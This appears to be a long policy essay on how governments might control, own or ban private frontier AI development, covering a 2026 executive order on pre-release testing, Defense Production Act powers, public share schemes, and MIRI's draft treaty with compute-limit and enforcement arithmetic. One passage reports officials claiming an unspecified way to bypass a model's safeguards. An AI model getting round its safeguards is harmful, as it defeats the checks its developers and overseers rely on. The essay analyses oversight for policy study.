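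President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites frontier developers to let the government examine their models before release. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), officials would write a classified test of hacking ability and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had until 1 August to design the system.

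The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026). Even compulsory reporting of large training runs, the mildest control on model development in Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization*, had lapsed by then, so formal controls on training were weaker in 2026 than in 2024.

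Informal controls had become stronger. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access to their models and regular consultation before major launches. Companies that want government contracts, electricity connections and export permits have good reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

Around the time of the order, the government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to The Cairo Review, officials believed they knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards but gave no specifics. Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing capacity, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. The company soon returned to the market, and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, led one independent ranking by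 November.

It was unclear who had the authority to delay a model that its developer considered ready. Intelligence agencies, the White House, Amazon and Anthropic seem to have improvised a decision. According to press accounts, the NSA's later request that companies pause their cryptography research was similarly informal. These interventions were quick, which is useful if a model is dangerous. But companies could not know the rules in advance, and outsiders could not judge whether officials had good reasons.

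The Cairo Review predicts that American control will grow in stages. The government would first demand information, then set conditions on training and release, and then build the companies' models into its own classified work. It would consider full nationalization only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred. In 2026 the stages overlapped, since the NSA was already using a frontier model in its operations while testing remained voluntary.

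### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth dropped his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Carrying it out would have tested how much a president can demand from an AI company without a new law. The act, which dates from the Korean War, contains several separate powers. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule relied on the mildest of these. Agencies routinely use another to give defence orders priority, including orders for software.

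A president could use the Defense Production Act's strongest powers, those over contracts and supplies, to claim chips for a national project. The Act lets the president allocate supplies on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the 1950s and redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so few courts have ruled on its limits.

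Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on whether the government is asking for something the company already makes. If the Pentagon demanded Claude without Anthropic's conditions of use, the government would say it wanted the same model on different terms, while Anthropic would say it sold no such product. He thinks the question is close but that the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government.

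An order to retrain Claude and remove its built-in restraints would be harder to defend. It looks much more like a demand for a new product, and by default the regulations let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. Courts might also treat a company's training decisions as speech protected by the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when officials claim very large powers under vague laws, and it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that principle.

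This suggests that a president who wanted a national AI project could obtain computing time more easily than engineers' skills. Cloud companies already sell computing time, so an order for most of it would fit the Act fairly well, but an order requiring a laboratory's engineers to build a different kind of model would fit badly. Judges might still block the order for computing time if they saw it as a way to close an industry that Congress had never voted to close. When Rozenshtein wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2026, so any later use depends on Congress having renewed it.

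The Act does not let a president take ownership of a company. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A threat to use the Act can still change what companies do. By late February other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

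### Shares for the public

President Trump suggested in June that the government might form a "partnership" with major AI companies and that the public could receive "pieces" of them. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported him saying that Americans would like AI better if they benefited from its success. The administration had already taken stakes in more than 20 companies in other industries, including the chipmaker Intel. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported talks about OpenAI giving the government 5% of its shares. No such deal appears to have followed by December.

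Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on 18 June, when he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund. At the share prices of the time, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Paying out 5% of that each year would give everyone in the country a little over $1,000. Large companies with both AI and other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them so that the public received half of the AI business.

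A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list that Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission could block decisions it thought would hurt the public and push for ones it thought would help. Half the votes would be enough to block any shareholder proposal and usually enough to pass one, since many small shareholders don't vote. But shareholders normally elect directors and don't approve individual training runs, so the commission would have to work mainly through company boards.

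The bill would transfer ownership without banning anything. Companies could still train any model unless the commission stopped them. Sanders says the public must be able to slow AI down, and a commission that held half of every large American developer could ask them all to slow down so that none would fall behind the others. Chinese developers, however, could continue. The fund would also make every American's annual payment depend on AI profits, and voters might resent a commission that reduced the payment to slow the technology.

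Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute before Sanders introduced the bill, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) criticized both his plan and Trump's in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*. They argue that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the government's own shares, and that officials might favour a part-owned company when awarding contracts. The British Post Office did something similar when it held back the telephone to protect its income from telegrams. Huddleston and DeHaven also worry that officials could use their votes to limit what chatbots say about the government, or to obtain data on users.

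They compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, when nobody knew which companies would last, and warn against picking winners so early. The warning applies better to Trump's idea than to Sanders's bill, because the bill would take half of every large developer. R Street argues more broadly that competition reveals which technical approaches work, and that officials who co-owned the companies would have to choose among them. It prefers to share AI's profits through broad taxes and deal with its dangers through general regulation. A broad tax could raise money without the conflicts of interest, but it would not give the public a vote on what companies build, which Sanders also wants.

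At least two bills also mention full nationalization, though neither would itself nationalize a company. The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and interprets the wording as an early sign of contingency planning. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Energy Department consider nationalization as one option for dealing with superintelligence.

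### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, which courts usually set at market value. Somin, whom Huddleston and DeHaven quote, argues that calling Sanders's transfer a tax would not exempt it. Sanders's supporters can reply that courts have rarely treated a tax as a taking, however high the rate. But a tax that requires only a few companies to hand over half their own shares resembles a seizure more than most taxes do.

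Banning private training would cost the government less than buying developers' chips and model weights. In *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the part of the raisin crop it made farmers hand over under a rule meant to keep prices up. The Court also said that a limit on production might cost farmers just as much without being the same kind of taking. A ban on large training runs is closer to a production limit, while taking chips and model weights for a state laboratory would be like taking the raisins.

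Companies could still claim that a ban was severe enough to count as a taking. Judges would consider how much the owners lost and what they could reasonably have expected when they invested, and governments usually win such cases. This might tempt a government to ban training first and buy the companies after their shares collapsed. Courts would probably not let it pay the lower price, because they normally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plan to acquire the property.

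Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 makes it possible to estimate the price of buying the whole company. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company sold shares at $83 and that they rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. That implies about 18 billion shares. Fortune reported in early December that the shares were trading about 45% above the offer price.

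| Basis | Price per share | Price of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| End of the first day | $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| 4 December | $120 | $2.2 trillion |
| 4 December plus 30% | $156 | $2.8 trillion |

The last row includes the premium a buyer usually has to offer when shareholders can refuse to sell. If the government forced the sale, it would owe only the market value, but that value rose by around $700 billion in just over two weeks. At an interest rate of 4%, borrowing $2.2 trillion would cost about $87 billion a year. Sanders's figure of $7 trillion for half of the largest AI companies implies about $14 trillion for all of them.

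The government would own valuable companies in return, so most of the price would not be a loss if it ran them for profit. But if it bought them to slow AI down, it would destroy much of the value it had paid for.

### National laboratories from failed companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) propose that the government wait to nationalize the companies until they are cheap. They doubted that frontier AI would ever be reliably profitable, because models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months, customers are learning to use them sparingly, and Chinese and open-weight competitors give away similar ones.

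Schneier and Sanders propose that if investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should take over both companies and split each into a research laboratory and a data centre business. The research would move into public institutions like the existing national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The data centres would become regulated utilities, like water or electricity suppliers, perhaps with local or regional owners. The new laboratories would publish how their models work, train only on properly licensed data and carry no advertising. They would aim to make AI useful rather than to replace people with AGI. Public AI laboratories already operate in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, though none leads the field.

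The plan needs no ban, since other private companies could continue. It would also largely avoid the compensation problem, because shares in a failed company are worth little. Schneier and Sanders put the federal research budget at about $200 billion a year, so buying Anthropic at its 4 December price would have cost about eleven times that.

Anthropic's listing came three months after Schneier and Sanders's essay, and investors showed no sign of abandoning the company. Even if they did later, its best people might leave before the government took over. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. The Atomic Energy Commission avoided this problem by using contractors.

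### When public ownership beats a contract

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, presents an economic model that helps explain when a government should own a service and when it should pay a private company to provide it. The model starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. A government that hires a company to run a prison can specify the number of guards, but it can't specify good judgement about when to use force. Whoever owns the prison decides whatever the contract leaves open.

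In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but does *b*(*e*) of harm to quality, and the other effort improves quality by *β*(*i*). Society therefore gains

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and it cuts too much because it keeps the whole saving and ignores the harm. It improves quality too little because it has to bargain with the government to be paid for improvements and gets half the benefit.

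A public manager needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality, so the government can weigh any harm before agreeing. But the government could carry out some of the manager's ideas without the manager. If the manager is essential to only a fraction *λ* of the gains, bargaining gives them *λ*/2 of the gains. Public managers therefore have less reason than private owners to cut costs or improve quality.

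As an example, let *c*(*e*) = 4√*e*, *β*(*i*) = *k*√*i* and *λ* = ½, and suppose every dollar saved does *θ* dollars of harm. Each manager chooses the efforts that pay the manager best:

| Harm per dollar saved, *θ* | Scope for better quality, *k* | Society's gain with a private owner | Society's gain with a public owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

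In the middle row, the private owner saves 8 by cutting costs but causes 6 in harm and uses 4 in effort, so society loses 2. Better quality adds 3, for a total gain of 1. The public manager hardly cuts costs and makes smaller improvements, and society gains 1.9. Public ownership does better only in this row, where cutting costs is harmful and there is little scope for improvement.

Frontier AI seems to meet the condition about harm. A company can save time and money by shortening safety tests or spending less on security, and other people would suffer much of any resulting damage. Nobody can write a contract that simply requires a safe model, because researchers have no reliable test for one. But frontier AI does not meet the condition about improvement, at least for anyone who values more capable models. The last row describes that case, in which the private owner does better despite the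 harm.

People who consider more capable AI the main danger would count many of those improvements as losses. That strengthens the case for public ownership, but also the case for not building such systems at all. But the model implies that a public manager has less incentive to find better ways of making AI safe, because those are quality improvements too.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny saw a very strong case for public provision of the armed forces and a strong case for private production of weapons. Military AI does not fit neatly into either category. The Pentagon wanted to buy Claude as it would buy a weapon, but Anthropic's conditions gave a supplier a say in how the armed forces operated.

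The model's basic version assumes that the government wants what is best for society, so it leaves out the possibility that officials would misuse a powerful AI system. It also concerns a company that sells to the government, while AI companies sell mostly to the public. Competition can protect the quality that customers see, such as how well an AI model writes code, but customers may never learn that its developer skipped a safety test.

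### Bostrom's widely held companies

Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment would also spread ownership of AI companies, but by selling shares around the world. The host government would partner with the companies and help them with security.

Sanders's fund would give every American an equal stake for free, whereas Bostrom's investors would have to pay. Requiring payment avoids the constitutional problem, but it leaves out people with no savings unless their governments buy shares for them. Sanders's plan gives nothing to people outside the United States, while Bostrom's would let a pension fund in Kenya or the government of Brazil share in the profits. Foreign owners would also have less reason to want an American project to fail.

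Anthropic's listing put a small part of this plan into practice by offering 980 million shares, about 5% of the total. Spreading ownership widely would take many more sales, and the US government might object to foreign states buying large stakes in a strategic company.

Shares also protect foreigners less than they might appear to. The Pentagon dispute and the restriction on Fable 5 showed that the host government can interfere with a company's products without owning any of the company. A foreign investor would have a claim to dividends but no guarantee of access to the best models. Bostrom's approach relies on the host country respecting property rights and contracts even when AI becomes very powerful, which is when the country would have the strongest reasons to violate them.

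### China's steering of private laboratories

China outlawed private cryptocurrency businesses, but it has left most frontier AI development to private companies. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". The government can already influence AI laboratories in so many ways that it has little need to own them.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow national rules on content and data. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they control release much more than training. China is stricter about release than the United States, where testing before release remains voluntary, but it has no limit on training runs like the one that supporters of an international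 monopoly want.

The Chinese government also has influence through its purchasing and compute. The agency that supervises the country's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity, support open-source projects and help industry use AI. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, calls for the government to buy and lease compute, evaluate models and manage their risks from development to use, and it mentions national monitoring and dispatch of computing capacity. A private laboratory that depends on state-owned data centres and state customers has strong reasons to follow official priorities, even without orders.

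China's government treats AI differently from cryptocurrency because it expects AI to help the economy grow. Bitcoin exchanges offered the government little and threatened its control over money. AI companies supply models to factories, hospitals and public services, and their success depends on talented engineers who could work elsewhere. A takeover might drive those engineers away or overload them with reporting duties. So the government has promised in official documents to improve pay, make it easier to move between companies and research institutes, and support private business. A 2025 law also confirmed that private business is an important part of the economy.

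According to the Cairo Review, China might consider harsher measures if an essential laboratory resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious security or political incident, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. It might also act if the United States reached a dangerous level of AI capability first, or if Chinese companies moved too much of their computing abroad. Even then, the government would probably begin with stricter licences, compulsory access for officials and control over who received compute. It could make a laboratory work almost entirely for the state while the owners kept their shares.

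Each country's controls can encourage the other to tighten its own. Chinese analysts took the Pentagon dispute and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA as proof that the US government would not let private safety commitments limit its use of AI. Many American analysts already regard Chinese laboratories as effectively state-owned, although The Cairo Review found no evidence that the laboratories are deeply involved in military work. American restrictions may also help Chinese companies commercially. A foreign business that depended on Fable 5 learned that US officials could limit its access without a public explanation, while a business that had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model could keep using it.

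## Whether a ban on private frontier AI could be enforced

The most detailed design for a ban is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades, so governments would have to stop large training runs in their own laboratories as well as in companies. A government that banned private frontier AI but kept its own laboratory would need many of the same enforcement measures, because it would still have to find the chips, check how they were being used and deal with countries that refused to stop.

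### What the draft would forbid

The draft limits training by the amount of compute. Its drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training one. The rules are:

- Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.
- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
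- Training with more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit that MAGIC's designers also suggested, would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- Further training of models that already existed would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

The draft limits further training because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. It allows for continued use of these models and is meant only to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

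Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have 120 days to move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Large data centres could stay where they were.

Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and network measurements to check that nobody was training a large model. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections between groups of chips would make training impractical but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips that securely report their own use would make inspection easier, but Scher and colleagues think they are probably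 two to five years away.

The draft would also restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

### Inspections and the use of force

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Members could request inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the consensus rule would let either country veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would therefore rely heavily on its own satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom other members would offer asylum.

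Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If any country seemed to be trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the cyberattack that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

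A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The threat of force is least believable against the United States and China, where companies train most frontier models, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

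### How much computing 10^24 FLOP takes

An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a more realistic rate is 4 × 10^14. The time that one chip would need to reach the limit is

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 79 years.

A thousand chips would therefore take about a month. They would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices and draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, less than a thousandth of the power of the largest AI data centre. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 chips would take under 12 days, because they assume that the chips spend less time waiting and use less precise arithmetic, which they perform twice as fast.

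The draft leaves clusters of 16 chips unmonitored because, at the slower rate, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they could reach the limit on further training of existing models in about six months, so that limit would be harder to enforce.

OpenAI's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025, equal to 1.7 million H100s, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 25 minutes if all of it were used for one training run. A country that expelled inspectors could therefore resume frontier training very quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues chose to keep both so that people could go on using existing AI.

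### How far the limit would have to fall

Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year. The most recent broad estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (early 2026). The best guess there is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Scher and colleagues use threefold, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold by subjectively weighting the trends at different levels of capability.

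Suppose that a dangerous capability takes 10^24 FLOP today, or 1,000 chips for a month. The table shows how quickly that would change:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed for a month after 1 year | Chips needed for a month after 3 years | Limit needed after 3 years, in FLOP | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 625 | 244 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 8.8 years |
| 3-fold | 333 | 37 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.8 years |
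| 10-fold | 100 | 1 | 10^21 | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | 17 | less than 1 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 1 year |

By Epoch AI's best guess, after three years one chip could do the job in a month. The limit would have to fall a thousandfold, to a tenth of the level at which the draft now begins monitoring. Regulators could keep lowering it, but they would soon be inspecting small companies and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore consider the research restrictions necessary for the compute limit to work for long.

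The estimates are weak. Epoch AI notes that developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some results almost tenfold. A cap on training might also slow progress in efficiency, because some improvements help more as training runs get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two such improvements: the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

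But Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. In one early case, a small model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Strong models would still exist under the ban, so some of this progress could continue.

### Few chipmakers and very large data centres

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three firms dominate the memory that AI chips need. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories produce nearly all of the main processors. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore track most new chips, much as American officials tracked bomb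 material after 1946. The main exception is China's growing chip industry.

Most existing chips are also easy to find. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that most AI chips are in American data centres and that relatively few large sites hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. The largest site in November 2026, Amazon's at New Carlisle, had more than 1,000 megawatts of capacity. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, the US government could enforce a ban on much of the industry through a few cloud companies.

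Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could register clusters of 10,000 or more H100 chips on the first day, clusters of 1,000 in ten days and clusters of 100 in a hundred days. Clusters of 16 might take two years, and some single chips would never be registered. These are guesses. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues call it "unclear" how easily anyone could find 1,000 chips. A cluster of about that size could break the training limit in a month, so governments might fail to detect a site large enough to violate the ban.

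The number of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and its *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If officials tracked new chips from the factory, these would soon outnumber the old ones. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden rather than their share of the total.

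Frontier training still favours large sites, unlike bitcoin mining, but Barnett notes that AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to train across several locations.

### Smuggled chips, released models and foreign developers

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China despite American export controls. Together, 100,000 of these chips could reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and match Grok 4's training run in less than five months. Many owners probably hold the chips in small lots, and a site with 100,000 would be hard to hide. But inspectors would have to find nearly all of them, because even 1% of the lower estimate would be 1,000 chips, which could exceed the limit in a month if someone brought them together.

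A ban would also come too late for models that people can already download. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute put three of them above the draft's limit: Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24 FLOP), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (4.9 × 10^24) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10^24). Later open-weight models are more capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one of them, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 per attack.

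The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, and later a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers cannot train their models on the questions.

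Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American ban would not bind them. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Export controls might lengthen the six-month delay. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Chinese developers may also learn from American models and research, in which case they would slow down somewhat once the Americans stopped.

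### Training, running and research

A ban on frontier AI would be easiest to enforce against large training runs, because they need thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and many employees, any of whom could disclose the run. A government could probably stop nearly all runs on the scale of Grok 4's within its borders. Smaller runs, near 10^24 FLOP, would be much harder to stop, and better methods would make them more useful every year.

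A state laboratory would complicate enforcement abroad. Under a complete halt, any large training run would be a violation. If the United States exempted its own laboratory, China would have little reason to accept the limit, and inspectors would have to judge whether each large run was authorized.

Stopping people from running existing models is mostly impractical. Barnett notes that a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. A government could still close the large commercial services, because they need big data centres. Moonshot, whose weights anyone can now download, had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked computing capacity, Scientific American reported. Without big data centres, the public would lose convenient access, though determined users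 would keep their copies.

The draft would catch some of those users. It also requires monitoring of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so the full model would not fit in an unmonitored cluster. Smaller models would fit, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

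Advocates want a ban before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run it. Existing models might also become more dangerous without further training if users found better ways to prompt them or let them work on a problem for longer.

Research restrictions would be the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in risky organizations. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a small group with a new idea might need little equipment. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

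An American research ban would also face a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy rules violate free speech. A more efficient training method is less closely tied to a weapon than a bomb design is, so the government would probably have a weaker case for blocking its publication.

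AI itself may soon do much of this research. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective, and governments would have to monitor what AI systems were working on. A state laboratory that continued frontier research would make enforcement harder still, because any efficient methods that leaked from it would help illegal developers with only a few chips.

### Whether a leaky ban is worth having

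Scher and colleagues argue that even a pause of about five years might make the risk much lower than in the current race, though it might not be long enough. Researchers could use the time to work on controlling AI, and governments could prepare for unemployment and misuse. A ban would also stop developers from openly selling products, raising investment and recruiting staff, all of which frontier training depends on. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law because they want ordinary careers.

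The compute figures support this argument in the short run. With 2025 methods, a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 40 years to match Grok 4's training run. After two years of tenfold annual improvement in methods, the same cluster could reach Grok 4's capability in about five months. If methods improved only 1.6-fold a year over those two years, it would still need about 15 years. The delay therefore depends mainly on how much the ban slows research, and research is what inspectors are least able to check.

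Critics can reply that an imperfectly enforced ban would leave private AI development to people who ignore rules, working in secret with nobody to check their safety precautions. This is a serious problem if they come close to the frontier, but less so if they remain years behind, which again depends on research.

The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Barnett, who helped write it, recommends that governments meanwhile locate existing chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, require developers to report dangerous capabilities and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would not stop development, but they would make a later ban easier to enforce. He thinks governments should take them early because nobody can tell in advance when a ban will become unworkable. Barnett wants to keep a ban possible, but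 opponents of a ban could also support some of these measures, such as reporting, as protection against theft and misuse.

A system that tracks chips and researchers could also help a government oppress people. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think superintelligence would be worse, because it might give perhaps one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in the world. Their argument holds only if nobody builds superintelligence, and a government that banned private development while continuing its own would have both the surveillance system and the AI.
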